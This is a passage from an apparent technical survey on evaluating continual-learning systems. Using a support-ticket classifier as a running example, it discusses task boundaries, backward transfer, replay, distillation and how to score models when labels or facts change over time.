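Which learner is more useful at the end of the run depends on the work it will do. Let w be the share of incoming cases that belong to the two old tasks, divided equally between them. A's accuracy on old tasks averages 0.55 and B's averages 0.745, so their overall accuracies are:

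A: 0.55w + 0.90(1−w)

B: 0.745w + 0.70(1−w)

A and B are equally accurate when w, the share of old cases in the work, is 0.20/0.395, or about 51%. If old cases make up 30% of the work, A gets 79.5% right and B 71.4%. If they make up 70%, A gets 65.5% right and B 73.2%. Final average accuracy weights every task equally, so after three tasks, old cases account for two thirds of the score.

This share grows with the number of tasks. Kim and colleagues point out that T−1 of the T tasks are old, so the score rewards retention much more than current learning. With the 20 tasks of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, old tasks have 95% of the weight. A common alternative, average incremental accuracy, averages accuracy over all tasks seen so far after each new task, then averages those values. Kim and colleagues find that it usually follows the same trend, because old tasks still dominate. But old tasks dominate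 only in longer runs. In the three-task example, they have 39% of the weight on this measure, and A is narrowly ahead, by 0.772 to 0.765. The old tasks' share passes one half at five tasks and reaches 71% at ten.

The ticket firm can choose its own weights instead of using any of these. It can count how many of last month's tickets were of kinds that first appeared in earlier months, and weight the last row of the matrix accordingly. If the firm publishes the whole matrix, a reader with a different mix of tickets can do the same calculation.

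### Final and cumulative performance

Reweighting the last row still gives a score for one version of the model, the one that exists at the end. Lesort and colleagues distinguish this from performance during learning. In their notation, c_t is the context at step t, θ_t stands for the model's weights after training on that context, and ℓ is the loss, so lower totals are better:

Final performance = Σ_{t=1..T} E_{(x,y)∼P(x,y|c_t)} [ℓ(f_{θ_T}(x), y)]

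Cumulative performance = Σ_{t=1..T} Σ_{(x,y)∼P(x,y|c_t)} ℓ(f_{θ_{t−1}}(x), y)

The first formula tests the final model, θ_T, on every context. The second tests θ_{t−1} on context t, before the model has trained on that context. Cumulative performance therefore corresponds to the entries just above the diagonal, R(t−1,t), and learning accuracy cannot be used in its place. The rows given for learners A and B do not include those entries, so we cannot tell from them which learner made fewer mistakes while learning.

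The difference matters in month 4, when the ticket router uses a classifier last trained on the records of month 3. If the classifier has learned the old policy perfectly, it sends all 1,000 refund requests to Billing, and the firm loses 10 percentage points of accuracy for the month. If the update at the end of the month corrects the problem, the diagonal entry for month 4 can be excellent even though every refund request that month went to the wrong queue.

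Lesort and colleagues recommend cumulative performance for systems that keep learning while in use, and final performance for models that developers freeze before deployment or must have validated first. The ticket router partly fits both descriptions, since each version is frozen for a month. Cumulative performance, calculated in monthly steps, matches what customers experience. Final performance would be the right score if the firm planned to stop updating the classifier in December and keep using it.

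With the shortest possible step, cumulative performance becomes online accuracy, in which the learner predicts each item before training on it. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) defines it as the share of correct predictions up to time t:

a_t = (1/t) · Σ_{i=1..t} 1[ŷ_i = y_i]

The bracket is 1 if the prediction ŷ_i matches the label y_i, and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't refer to tasks, but an experimenter can average the bracket's values within each task. According to *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), a downward trend in these averages over tasks of equal difficulty indicates that the model is losing its ability to learn.

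On real data, too, the method with the best online accuracy may not be the one that retains the most, though the trade-off is milder than between learners A and B. In CLOC, a model assigns each photograph in a stream to one of 712 location classes. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) compares rules for sampling training examples. A mixed rule gave the best online accuracy on CLOC, but uniform sampling retained far more. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023), two replay methods, GSS and MIR, did slightly better on past material but had lower online accuracy.

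How often the experimenter tests the learner also affects what a score can detect. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato note that the matrix can have more rows than tasks, up to one for every training example. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tests after every update and finds a "stability gap", in which accuracy on old tasks drops sharply when a new task begins and then recovers. Tests at the end of each task miss this drop, so the paper proposes reporting the minimum accuracy as well as the average. The minimum would add little for the ticket firm, because its customers never use a half-trained classifier, but it would be useful for a system that answers users while it trains, since they would be exposed to every drop.

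### The same classifier with different boundaries

All the scores that use the matrix also depend on the task cut, since the cut determines its rows and columns. Take the four months from month 4 to month 7, when neither the routing policy nor the objective changes. Suppose the monthly updates produce these accuracies:

| After the update for | Month 4 tickets | Month 5 tickets | Month 6 tickets | Month 7 tickets |
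|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 0.90 | | | |
| Month 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | | |
| Month 6 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 | |
| Month 7 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

If each month is a task, backward transfer is the average of −0.20, −0.15 and −0.10, which is −0.15. If each task covers two months, accuracy on the first task is 0.85 when it ends (the average of 0.80 and 0.90) and 0.725 at the end of the run, so backward transfer is −0.125. The classifier, its training and its predictions are the same in both cases. The score improves because the classifier's forgetting of month 4 tickets during month 5 now happens before the first task is measured, so backward transfer doesn't count it. If all four months form one task, there is no earlier task to forget and backward transfer is undefined.

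Final average accuracy is 0.7875 under both the monthly and the two-month cut, but only because the tasks are equal in size. If month 4 is one task and months 5 to 7 are another, the average falls to 0.758 because the month 4 tickets have half the weight. An average over individual tickets would still be 0.7875.

Korte and colleagues conclude that, in general, if the training procedure does not use the task boundaries, moving them should not change the loss or accuracy on each example, though forgetting and transfer can still change. But many procedures do use the boundaries. At the end of each task, elastic weight consolidation calculates which weights are important, and a replay method may choose which examples to keep. For these methods, moving the boundaries changes the model as well as the score.

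### Forty weeks of network traffic, cut three ways

Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, used a recorded stream to test the effect of how data is divided into tasks. They took 40 weeks of traffic data from a Czech internet provider, summarised at ten-minute intervals, and selected the 100 addresses with the densest records. A small transformer used two days of data on 12 features to predict one of them, average duration, for the next ten minutes.

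They divided the stream into windows of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives 31, 9 or 6 complete tasks. Each length is a whole number of weeks plus two days, so the starting weekday always moves forward by two days from one task to the next. Within each task, they used 80% of the samples for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The model and the training budget stayed the same.

Filat and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning, replay, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and learning without forgetting (LwF). LwF uses distillation to keep the model's outputs close to those of a copy saved before the current task. Because the model predicts a number, their matrix contains mean squared errors instead of accuracies. They reversed the subtraction in backward transfer so that a positive value still means improvement on old tasks. The table gives their results, with errors multiplied by 1,000.

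| Score and window | Fine-tuning | Replay | EWC | LwF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 9 days | 12.58 | 13.04 | 13.43 | 12.57 |
| Average error, 30 days | 10.58 | 10.88 | 10.77 | 10.52 |
| Average error, 44 days | 30.38 | 30.88 | 26.95 | 27.04 |
| Backward transfer, 9 days | 0.36 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Backward transfer, 30 days | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Backward transfer, 44 days | −5.65 | −1.95 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
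| Forgetting, 9 days | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Forgetting, 30 days | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Forgetting, 44 days | 5.71 | 2.15 | −0.27 | −0.54 |

The backward transfer of plain fine-tuning is 0.36 at 9 days, 0.10 at 30 days and −5.65 at 44 days. Taken alone, the 9-day or 30-day results suggest that this stream causes almost no forgetting and that protection is unnecessary, while the 44-day results suggest the opposite. The ranking of the methods also changes. Replay has the best backward transfer at 9 and 30 days but comes third at 44, while EWC moves from third to first. EWC also has the highest average error of the four methods at 9 days and the lowest at 44.

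The formula a paper uses can change how a method ranks. In the 9-day results, replay has the best backward transfer of the four methods because its error on old tasks ended well below the level measured right after training on them. It also has the most forgetting because that error ended slightly above its lowest point.

Filat and colleagues divided the target values in each task by the largest value in that task's training data, so the same miss in the same week can produce a different error score under a different cut. This makes error levels unreliable to compare between cuts. A longer window will usually contain a higher maximum, which would make the errors smaller, so the rescaling does not readily explain why they were two and a half to three times as large at 44 days as at 30. But with only six tasks, one badly scaled task could change the average substantially. The ranking of the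 four methods within one cut is more reliable because they all had the same targets.

Filat and colleagues also don't report how much results vary between repeated runs. The difference between 12.57 and 12.58 is therefore meaningless, and even the larger reversals could be partly due to chance. They acknowledge that the study covers only one kind of data.

The experiment also does not separate how dividing the stream affects scoring from how it affects training. Plain fine-tuning has no special step at a task boundary, but here it went over each task repeatedly until the validation error stopped improving, so a longer window gave it more data to mix together before moving on. Its average error changed along with its backward transfer, as one would expect if the different divisions produced different models. The results support the claim that a benchmark's designer can change the outcome by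 choosing the window, but they don't show how much the outcome would change if the same model were scored in three ways.

### Checking a cut before training

Filat and colleagues also propose a way to find out, before training anything, whether a cut is fragile. They first measure how much the data differs between each pair of neighbouring tasks, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves, to turn one distribution into another. The collection of these distances is the plasticity profile. The distances between tasks further apart in time form the stability profile, which reflects whether old patterns return. To compare two cuts τ and σ, they combine the differences between their profiles:

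D(τ,σ) = [½ · D_plasticity(τ,σ)² + ½ · D_stability(τ,σ)²]^½

They then move every internal boundary at random by up to one day, calculate D between the original cut and the altered one, and average the result over many repetitions. They call this average BPS, expanding it as both Boundary-Profile Stability and Boundary-Profile Sensitivity. The second name fits better, because a high value means that the cut is fragile. For example, if traffic changes abruptly on one date, a boundary on that date separates two different tasks, but moving it by a day leaves one of the tasks with a mixture of old and new traffic.

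BPS averaged 0.12 for 9-day windows, 0.08 for 30-day windows and 0.06 for 44-day windows, but its variation between addresses was about as large as these averages. The order was the same when Filat and colleagues started all the windows two days later. Part of this pattern may come from the design, because a one-day shift is 11% of a 9-day window but only 2% of a 44-day one.

BPS is a poor warning about scores in this study. The 44-day cut has the lowest BPS and so should be the most robust, yet it produces the extreme results and the changed ranking. The 30-day and 44-day cuts also have the most similar profiles of any pair (a distance of 0.75, compared with 0.85 between 9 and 30 days and 1.19 between 9 and 44), but their scores are far apart. BPS measures how much small boundary shifts change the data in the tasks, not how much a change of window length affects a trained model. Testing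 whether it predicts unstable scores would require training models on the shifted boundaries, which Filat and colleagues did not do.

### Granularity, order and grouping in other experiments

Korte and colleagues studied how dividing the stream into tasks matters, using synthetic data so they could control how the stream changed. One small neural network, the teacher, produced the correct outputs, and a larger one, the student, learned to reproduce them. The teacher's weights moved gradually along a fixed path, so the correct outputs changed too. Korte and colleagues represented the path by 5, 10 or 50 tasks and divided 10,000 training examples equally among them, or 2,000, 1,000 or 200 per task. The student trained for ten passes over each task, and they repeated the experiment with five starting points for the student.

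After the last task, they measured the student's error on every task along the path. When they divided the path more finely, the error was higher on parts where the teacher differed most from its final state and lower on parts where it was similar, even if the student had met those parts much earlier. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed this pattern. When they shuffled the tasks, retention no longer depended on a task's position on the path. So a statement such as "the model forgets the oldest material first" may reflect the order of the tasks more than a property of the model.

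Korte and colleagues describe this as cutting one trajectory at different levels of granularity, but changing the number of tasks also changed the training data. The teacher is fixed within each task, so a student is trained on five versions of the teacher if there are five tasks and fifty if there are fifty. A stricter test would generate one drifting set of 10,000 examples and then move only the task boundaries. They also present the results only as curves, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge.

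A study of knowledge graphs shows a clearer reversal between methods, though it also changes what each task contains. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "Paris, capital of, France". Jhajj and Lin (2025), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, divided 272,115 triples into four tasks in two ways, by keeping all triples with the same relation together and by assigning triples at random. They ran each condition with five random seeds.

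| Division into tasks | Forgetting, plain training | Forgetting, EWC |
|---|---|---|
| By relation | 12.62% ± 0.35 | 6.85% ± 0.33 |
| At random | 2.81% ± 0.34 | 5.08% ± 0.22 |

Jhajj and Lin emphasise that EWC almost halves forgetting when they divide the triples by relation, and that its results vary less between the two divisions. In the second row of the table, EWC also forgets more than plain training when the division is random. The differences are several times larger than the variation between seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

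Dividing the data at random is a useful control, because any forgetting that remains can't come from a change in the distribution. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, attribute about half the gap between continual and ordinary training in their experiments to the data arriving in pieces. When the pieces all came from the same distribution, the continual learning methods they tested did no better than plain training. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) splits an image dataset into 4, 8 and 12 such pieces and reports a gap between training on them in sequence and joint training, even for a set of models designed to retain everything. A benchmark score that appears to measure adaptation to change may therefore largely reflect the effect of dividing the data.

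How the classes are divided into tasks does not always change the ranking of methods. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) divides the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, an image dataset, into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. Every method does worse as the number of tasks increases, but the paper's proposed method stays ahead in all three cases. This comparison is more convincing than a result from a single division, and it required only three versions of the same benchmark.

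### Reporting several cuts and a score without one

An evaluator can separate the two effects of a cut by fixing the training schedule first. The ticket firm updates its classifier monthly, so it should also train monthly in the test, save all twelve versions, and then calculate the scores with tasks of one, two and three months, which requires no further training. If the firm can also change how often it updates the classifier, it can retrain on a different schedule as a separate experiment. It should repeat each run with several seeds to distinguish an effect of the cut from chance.

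A run on randomly divided data is also worthwhile. The firm can shuffle the year's tickets, divide them into twelve equal parts and train on those in sequence. Comparing the result with joint training shows how much performance is lost just by dividing the data, and comparing it with the chronological run shows how much more is lost because the tickets change over the year.

Two further scores require no task boundaries. Online accuracy measures performance on current data, although a learner can inflate it by repeating recent labels. The other score measures retention. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* describes holding out 1% of CLOC, sampled evenly over time, and testing the final model on the held-out past items. For the ticket firm, 1% would be 100 tickets a month, or 1,200 over the year. At about 90% accuracy, the margin of error is roughly 2 percentage points for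 the year but 6 for a single month, so the firm should hold out more to find out which months the classifier has forgotten. It would also have to relabel the refund requests from months 1 to 3, because otherwise the change of policy would count as forgetting.

If replay beats EWC with monthly tasks and loses with quarterly ones, the firm should publish both results. It can then choose a method by online accuracy and accuracy on the held-out tickets, weighted by how many old and new cases it expects next year.

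## Testing when the correct labels change

The firm has to relabel its held-out refund requests because a new policy made their old labels wrong. Other changes need different treatment. The firm might open a queue for a kind of ticket it has never received, split an existing queue, move tickets between queues, or receive the same kinds of ticket in different proportions.

| Change | Example | Effect on a label that staff recorded earlier |
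|---|---|---|
| A label is added | The firm starts selling through resellers and opens a queue for them | Still correct |
| A label is split | Technical becomes Outages and Bugs | Correct but too coarse |
| The correct label of an old input changes | Refund requests move from Billing to Retention | Wrong |
| The mix of classes changes | A faulty release doubles the number of Technical tickets | Still correct, but the best guess for an unclear ticket may change |

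Class-incremental benchmarks such as Split CIFAR-100 test added labels thoroughly. They leave out splits and changed answers.

### How the mix of classes alters the best answer

Lesort and colleagues define one form of virtual drift as a change in P(y), the share of each class, while P(x|y), the inputs that each class produces, and P(y|x) stay the same. This is possible only when no input can come from two classes. When classes overlap, a change in how often each class appears also changes P(y|x), even though every recorded label is still right.

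Suppose that half of all Technical tickets and a quarter of all Billing tickets mention the payment page, and ignore the other two queues. Write a for Technical, b for Billing and x for a ticket that mentions the page. Bayes' rule gives the probability that such a ticket is Technical:

P(a|x) = P(x|a)·P(a) / [P(x|a)·P(a) + P(x|b)·P(b)]

With equal numbers of Technical and Billing tickets, the probability that the ticket is Technical is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.125), or 2/3. If Technical tickets fall to 20% of the total, the probability is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.20), or 1/3. The best queue for the ticket changes from Technical to Billing, although nobody has changed a rule and customers write as before.

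Overall accuracy can rise when the mix of labels changes, even if the classifier gets no better at any class. For example, a classifier might send tickets that mention the payment page to Technical and all others to Billing. If it gets half of the Technical tickets and three quarters of the Billing tickets right, its accuracy is 62.5% when the two classes are equally common. When Technical falls to 20% of tickets, its accuracy rises to 70%, although sending every ticket to Billing would now score 80%. The average of the two per-class accuracies stays at 62.5%. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy for each class along with the share of tickets in each class.

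If only the mix of classes has changed, a developer can correct the classifier without retraining it by multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescaling the results to sum to one. In the example, 2/3 × 0.4 and 1/3 × 1.6 become 0.27 and 0.53, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. This correction is a useful baseline. If a continual learning method does no better, the test shows only that the method learned the new proportions.

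### How old test labels reverse a ranking

A policy change does more damage to a test. Suppose the firm keeps 100 test tickets from months 1 to 3. It includes 20 refund requests, twice their usual share, to measure accuracy on them more precisely. Before the change, the classifier labels 18 of the refund requests and 72 of the other 80 tickets correctly, for an overall accuracy of 90%.

The firm then tries two ways of updating it. Learner C picks up the new policy and sends the 18 refund requests to Retention. Learner D keeps sending them to Billing. Both send the other two refund requests to Technical, which is wrong under either policy, and both still get 72 of the remaining 80 tickets right.

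| Test | Learner C, new policy | Learner D, old policy |
|---|---|---|
| All tickets, old labels | 72% | 90% |
| All tickets, corrected labels | 90% | 72% |
| Refund requests removed | 90% | 90% |
| Refund requests only, corrected labels | 90% | 0% |

Scored against the old labels, learner C appears to have lost 18 points of accuracy to forgetting, and the firm would choose learner D, which misroutes every refund request. This error equals the share of test items whose label has changed multiplied by the accuracy on them, or 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. If refund requests made up their usual 10% of test items, they would still lower learner C's score by 9 points.

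Using corrected labels fixes the ranking, but backward transfer can still be negative when a learner has forgotten nothing. Learner D answers every ticket as it did before the change, yet its accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, giving a backward transfer of −0.18. It has failed to update, which needs a different remedy from forgetting. Reporting accuracy separately for items whose labels changed and items whose labels did not, as in the last two rows of the table, distinguishes the two failures.

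### When a label is split into finer ones

*IIRC* (Abdelsalam, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2020) introduces a benchmark in which labels become more precise over time. A model first learns broad classes such as "bear" and later receives pictures labeled "polar bear". In training it gets only the label that belongs to the current task, but in the test it must give both. The CIFAR-100 version has 15 broad and 100 fine classes in 22 tasks, and the ImageNet version has 85 broad and 998 fine classes in 35 tasks. In the CIFAR version, if a fine class belongs to a broad class, 40% of its pictures carry the broad label and 80% carry the fine label, so about 20% appear twice, once with each label.

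Plain accuracy doesn't suit a test with two correct answers. If Y is the set of correct labels for a picture and Ŷ the set that the model predicts, the score is:

(|Y ∩ Ŷ| / |Y ∪ Ŷ|) · (|Y ∩ Ŷ| / |Ŷ|)

The first factor measures the overlap between the two sets, and the second penalizes extra labels. For a polar bear, the answer "bear, polar bear, whale" scores 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44. "Polar bear" alone and "bear" alone each score 0.5. A model that has lost the old label and a model that never learned the new one can therefore get the same score.

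At the end of the CIFAR version, replay with 20 stored pictures per class scored 0.13. Keeping every old picture raised the score to 0.35. A model that kept every old picture and also received all the labels introduced so far reached 0.63. More storage alone closed less than half of the gap between 0.13 and 0.63. The difference between 0.35 and 0.63 reflects more than corrected old labels, because the model that scored 0.63 also received both labels for new pictures.

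In *IIRC*, replayed pictures keep the labels they were stored with. As *Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for Incremental Implicitly-Refined Classification* (2022) explains, a polar bear stored as "bear" keeps that label throughout the run. The model may then see similar pictures labelled "bear" in memory and "polar bear" in the current task, with nothing to indicate that both labels are correct. Abdelsalam and colleagues suggest this conflict as one of two possible reasons why replay did badly. The other is that the current classes have many more training pictures than the stored ones.

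Models also make errors that a test on fine classes alone would miss. After ten further tasks, one version of iCaRL correctly labeled every whale as an aquatic mammal, but it also labeled 48% of aquatic mammals as whales, when only 20% were. LUCIR, another replay method, kept its old labels well but largely failed to learn new ones. Abdelsalam and colleagues warn that a falling score on an earlier task does not necessarily mean the model has forgotten it. A new fine label may now apply to that task's pictures, and the model loses points for not adding it.

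In *HCV*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) add a way to identify which fine classes belong to which broad ones, and report large gains for existing methods. This works because the old label is still correct (a polar bear is still a bear). *IIRC* therefore tests whether a model can connect an old label with a new one, but not whether it can discard an old label.

### Relabeling old data or labeling new data

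An organisation that refines its labels also has to decide whether to pay annotators to relabel old data or to label new data. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) compared these two options under the same labeling budget. The makers of Mapillary, a collection of street scenes, relabeled their old pictures when they refined their classes, while the makers of the driving dataset Argoverse labeled new data.

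Unlike most continual learning tests, this one lets the learner keep all its old data, and it scores the learner only on the newest set of labels. Lin and colleagues used CIFAR-100, Mapillary and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose labels they refined from biological order to species. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes, in per cent. For Mapillary, it gives the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

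| Data for training on the new labels | CIFAR-100, 20 to 100 classes | iNaturalist, 123 to 810 classes | Mapillary, 66 to 116 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data, relabeled | 65.30 | 71.26 | 29.05 |
| New data only | 65.83 | 73.64 | 30.39 |
| New data, plus old data with its old labels | 68.74 | 82.98 | 31.05 |
| The same data, using the links between old and new labels | 70.42 | 84.34 | 31.41 |
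| Old and new data, all with new labels | 71.30 | 84.51 | 31.73 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that one should always label new data. The first two rows alone would not support so firm a rule, since the difference on CIFAR-100 is about as large as the variation between runs, and they trained each Mapillary model only once. The third row supports it better. Labeling new data leaves the organisation with twice as many pictures, and the old, coarse labels on half of them are very useful, adding more than nine points on iNaturalist.

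The links between old and new labels let the classifier keep learning from old tickets. Suppose the firm splits Technical into Outages and Bugs. For an old ticket labeled Technical, the classifier gives Outages a probability of 0.3, Bugs 0.4 and Billing 0.3. Its probability for Technical is the sum of the first two, 0.7, and the loss is −log 0.7. Training raises that sum without specifying which of the two new queues is right. The best results in the table also use the model's own predictions as extra labels. One method sets the probabilities of labels that contradict the old one, here Billing, to zero and rescales the rest, which gives 0.43 for Outages and 0.57 for Bugs.

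The comparison assumes that old and new data cost the same to label. An annotator who already knows that a ticket is Technical might need less time to choose between two finer queues. Lin and colleagues reply that most benchmark makers relabel from scratch to avoid carrying over old mistakes. The model in the last row of the table did not use the links between labels, so its score is not a true upper limit. In a version of iNaturalist with four periods, the best method that used these links reached 85.3%, compared with 84.6% for a model trained with new labels on all the data.

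This advice is about training data. To measure whether a classifier still handles old cases, an evaluator needs old inputs with current labels, which labeling new data does not provide.

Real revisions often do more than split classes. Mapillary's makers also merged classes, putting some children and police officers into a new class called "special subject". Summing probabilities works best when every new label comes from a single old one, and on Mapillary it did no better by itself than training on both sets of labels side by side (31.04 compared with 31.05). Under the firm's refund policy, Retention also now combines tickets from two old queues. But a ticket with an old Billing label now belongs in either Billing or Retention, so the firm could still train on the sum of those two probabilities.

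The segmentation protocols that label an object "background" until its own task arrives have a similar problem, known as background shift. Lesort and colleagues cite 2020 work by Cermelli and colleagues for this problem. It also occurs when real datasets are revised, as when a later version of Mapillary split the first version's background class into traffic islands, temporary barriers and other classes. An evaluator can avoid a contradiction between old and new labels by reading the old "background" label as "background or anything named later".

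Background shift can also run the other way, when a bicycle that the model learned to recognise in the first task is labelled as background in the second. Training on these labels makes the model forget bicycles, even if it would not have forgotten them by accident. A fair test needs labels for every class introduced so far, including classes that are unlabelled in the current training images. *CLEO* (2024) studies evolving labels in segmentation, motivated by autonomous driving, and finds that existing class-incremental methods adapt to them poorly.

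### When the old answer becomes wrong

Lesort and colleagues note that researchers in online learning have often studied inputs whose correct label changes. One example in continual learning is *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2021), which simulated a user whose tastes change. The experimenters labeled every class in five image datasets either "like" or "dislike". The classes arrived one after another, and after every three or four stable ones the experimenters changed the labels of two. This is real concept drift because the labels changed while the images stayed the same.

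Korycki and Krawczyk also explain why a replay memory can keep obsolete labels. Some replay methods group similar stored pictures within each label. If the user stops liking trucks, new truck pictures arrive labeled "dislike", and the method puts them in a group of disliked pictures. The old group of liked trucks receives no new pictures, so it never changes, and the method continues to train on it.

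Their remedy is to compare each new picture with the nearest group, whatever that group's label, and to record the labels of recent arrivals. If most of them disagree with the group, the whole group changes its label. If they are divided, the group may split. The method also draws less often from groups with mixed labels. Where c₁ and c₂ are the counts of the two most common labels, the probability of drawing from a group is:

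tanh(4 · (c₁ − c₂) / (c₁ + c₂))

A group whose recent labels all agree is almost certain to contribute. A group split 60 to 40 contributes 66% of the time, and an evenly split group never contributes.

Most replay methods have no such check. They commonly fill the memory by reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of everything seen so far. Suppose the firm stores 5,000 tickets this way. When it updates the classifier at the end of month 4, about 500 of the stored tickets are refund requests, all labeled Billing. If training gives the memory and the current month equal weight, half of the refund requests it uses are labeled Retention and half are labeled Billing. Their wording is the same, so the loss is lowest when the classifier gives each queue a probability of 50%.

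Later updates dilute the old labels only slowly. In the update at the end of month t, the share of refund requests with the wrong label is ½ · 3/(t − 1), which is 38% in month 5 and still 14% in month 12. The formula does not include the size of the memory, so a larger memory would not reduce this share.

Distillation can preserve an old answer even if the firm deletes every old ticket. Suppose the firm uses learning without forgetting, and the model's saved copy from month 3 gives a refund request in month 4 a 90% probability of Billing and 10% of Retention. If matching the copy counts as much as matching the staff's new label, Retention, the loss is lowest at 45% for Billing and 55% for Retention. If matching the copy counts twice as much, the loss is lowest at 60% for Billing. Billing becomes the more likely answer when the weight on matching the copy exceeds 1.25. A firm that tuned this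 weight on a benchmark with fixed labels has no reason to expect it to be below 1.25.

### Replacing outdated examples in memory

Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, measured the effect of outdated memory when the images of already learned classes change but their labels stay the same. This is domain drift in old classes. They illustrate it with kittens that grow into adult cats but are still cats. In their experiments, they strongly rearranged the images.

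The paper's method, memory realignment, checks old classes when they reappear. If the pictures of a class have changed, it replaces the stored examples of that class with new ones. The paper compares this method with doing nothing and with full relearning, which retrains on a complete new set of labeled examples. The table gives final average accuracy for plain replay on Split CIFAR-10 with one such change.

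| Condition | 500 stored pictures | 5,000 stored pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures never change | 34.37 | 66.17 |
| Pictures change, memory left alone | 32.36 | 47.56 |
| Pictures change, memory realigned | 51.88 | 73.92 |
| Pictures change, full relearning | 56.00 | 75.27 |

After the change, the model lost nearly 19 points with the large memory and only 2 with the small one. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a model with a small memory forgets so much anyway that outdated examples have less influence on it. The large memory still gave the better result after the change, so the smaller drop is not a reason to store less. A small memory does not always keep the drop small, either. ER-ACE, a variant of replay with a modified loss function, lost almost 20 points with 500 stored pictures.

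Both ways of adapting scored higher than the run in which nothing changed. One likely reason is that the runs with drift give the model fresh examples of old classes, which never return in the standard run. Some of the gain may therefore come from relaxing non-backtracking. Realignment failed in some harder cases. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it lowered the accuracy of one replay method from 10.74% to 7.32% when the memory held 500 pictures.

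The method would need changes before it could handle the refund policy. It detects drift by comparing how uncertain a pretrained network is about new and stored examples with the same label. The outdated refund requests are in memory under Billing, while new ones arrive under Retention. If the detector reacted only to the unfamiliar tickets in Retention, realignment would delete valid Retention tickets and keep the outdated ones under Billing. A detector that looked only at the wording of tickets would miss the change, because customers write as they did before. But the firm doesn't need a detector, because it chose the date of the change and can relabel or delete the stored refund requests that day.

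### Facts that change in language models

A language model learns facts from text, and most old text isn't updated when the facts change. *TiC-LM* (2025) is a web-scale benchmark for this problem that continues a model's pretraining as time passes. Replay here means mixing older text with the new.

Replaying older text should help with facts that are still true but seldom appear in recent pages, such as the year a bridge opened. It should hurt where a fact has changed, such as who runs a company or which options a software command accepts, because old pages contain the outdated answer. The best amount of replay therefore depends on how quickly a subject changes, and one setting is unlikely to suit both history and software manuals.

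An average over all questions can conceal the harm. Suppose a test has 800 questions whose answers have not changed and 200 whose answers have. With little replay, a model answers 80% of the unchanged questions and 70% of the changed ones correctly. With more replay, it answers 85% and 55% correctly. The average rises from 78% to 79%, even though accuracy on the changed questions falls by 15 percentage points. A low loss on old text is similarly ambiguous, because the model may be remembering facts that still hold or predicting statements that are no longer true.

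A question in text can include a date, which keeps old and new answers from conflicting. Image labels usually lack this option. "Who ran the company in 2019?" has one correct answer that will not change, and a model can know it along with the name of the current head. In the migration test in *Continual Learning Bench*, the layout of the database serves the same purpose as the date. Undated questions about the present need new answers whenever the facts change, so a test that includes them should record when someone last checked each answer.

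### Choosing labels for old test items

Lesort and colleagues describe two possible aims when a label changes. The model should either treat the current label as the true one and forget the old one, or remember both. An evaluator has to choose an aim before scoring, because the same behaviour counts as success under one and failure under the other. The old policy is no longer useful for routing tickets. But a firm may still want the old answer if it has to explain why a refund request went to Billing in month 2, and so may a doctor who has to interpret an old diagnosis.

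If only the current answer matters, the firm should relabel its old test tickets. Its 1% test sample contains about 300 tickets from months 1 to 3, of which about 30 are refund requests. Staff only need to check tickets labeled Billing, since the policy moved nothing else. The firm should also keep the old label and record the dates on which each label was valid. For refund requests, Billing applies until the end of month 3 and Retention from month 4. The firm can then reproduce its earlier scores, and if the policy changes again, it can add a line instead of repeating the work. If staff confirm some queues weeks late, the firm should use the date of the ticket, not the date of the record, to decide which rule applies.

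If the old answer has to remain available, the classifier needs the date in its input. The firm can test this by presenting the same refund request twice, dated month 2 and month 5, and counting the pair as correct only if the classifier answers Billing for month 2 and Retention for month 5.

Dropping the affected items takes the least work but gives the least information. With the refund requests removed, learners C and D both score 90%, and the evaluator can no longer tell which of them follows the firm's policy. Dropping items makes sense when nobody can establish today's correct label, for instance because it depends on details the firm did not keep. The evaluator should then report how many items were dropped and test the new rule on recent tickets.

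Whatever the firm does with its old items, it should count how often the classifier still gives the outdated answer. Learner D does so for 18 of 20 refund requests and learner C for none, but you can't see this from total scores of 72% or 90%. Twenty refund requests are enough to tell these two learners apart, but not learners with more similar results. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 20 requests and about 4 with 200. The firm receives 1,000 refund requests a month, so it has enough for the larger sample.

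## Testing when new inputs keep arriving

The refund policy changed the correct label for kinds of requests that the classifier had already been trained on. New products pose a different problem, because the first tickets about the mobile app are unlike anything in the firm's records. Class-incremental benchmarks also introduce new kinds of input, but they draw them from a dataset that was complete before the test began.

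### How a finite pool shapes a test

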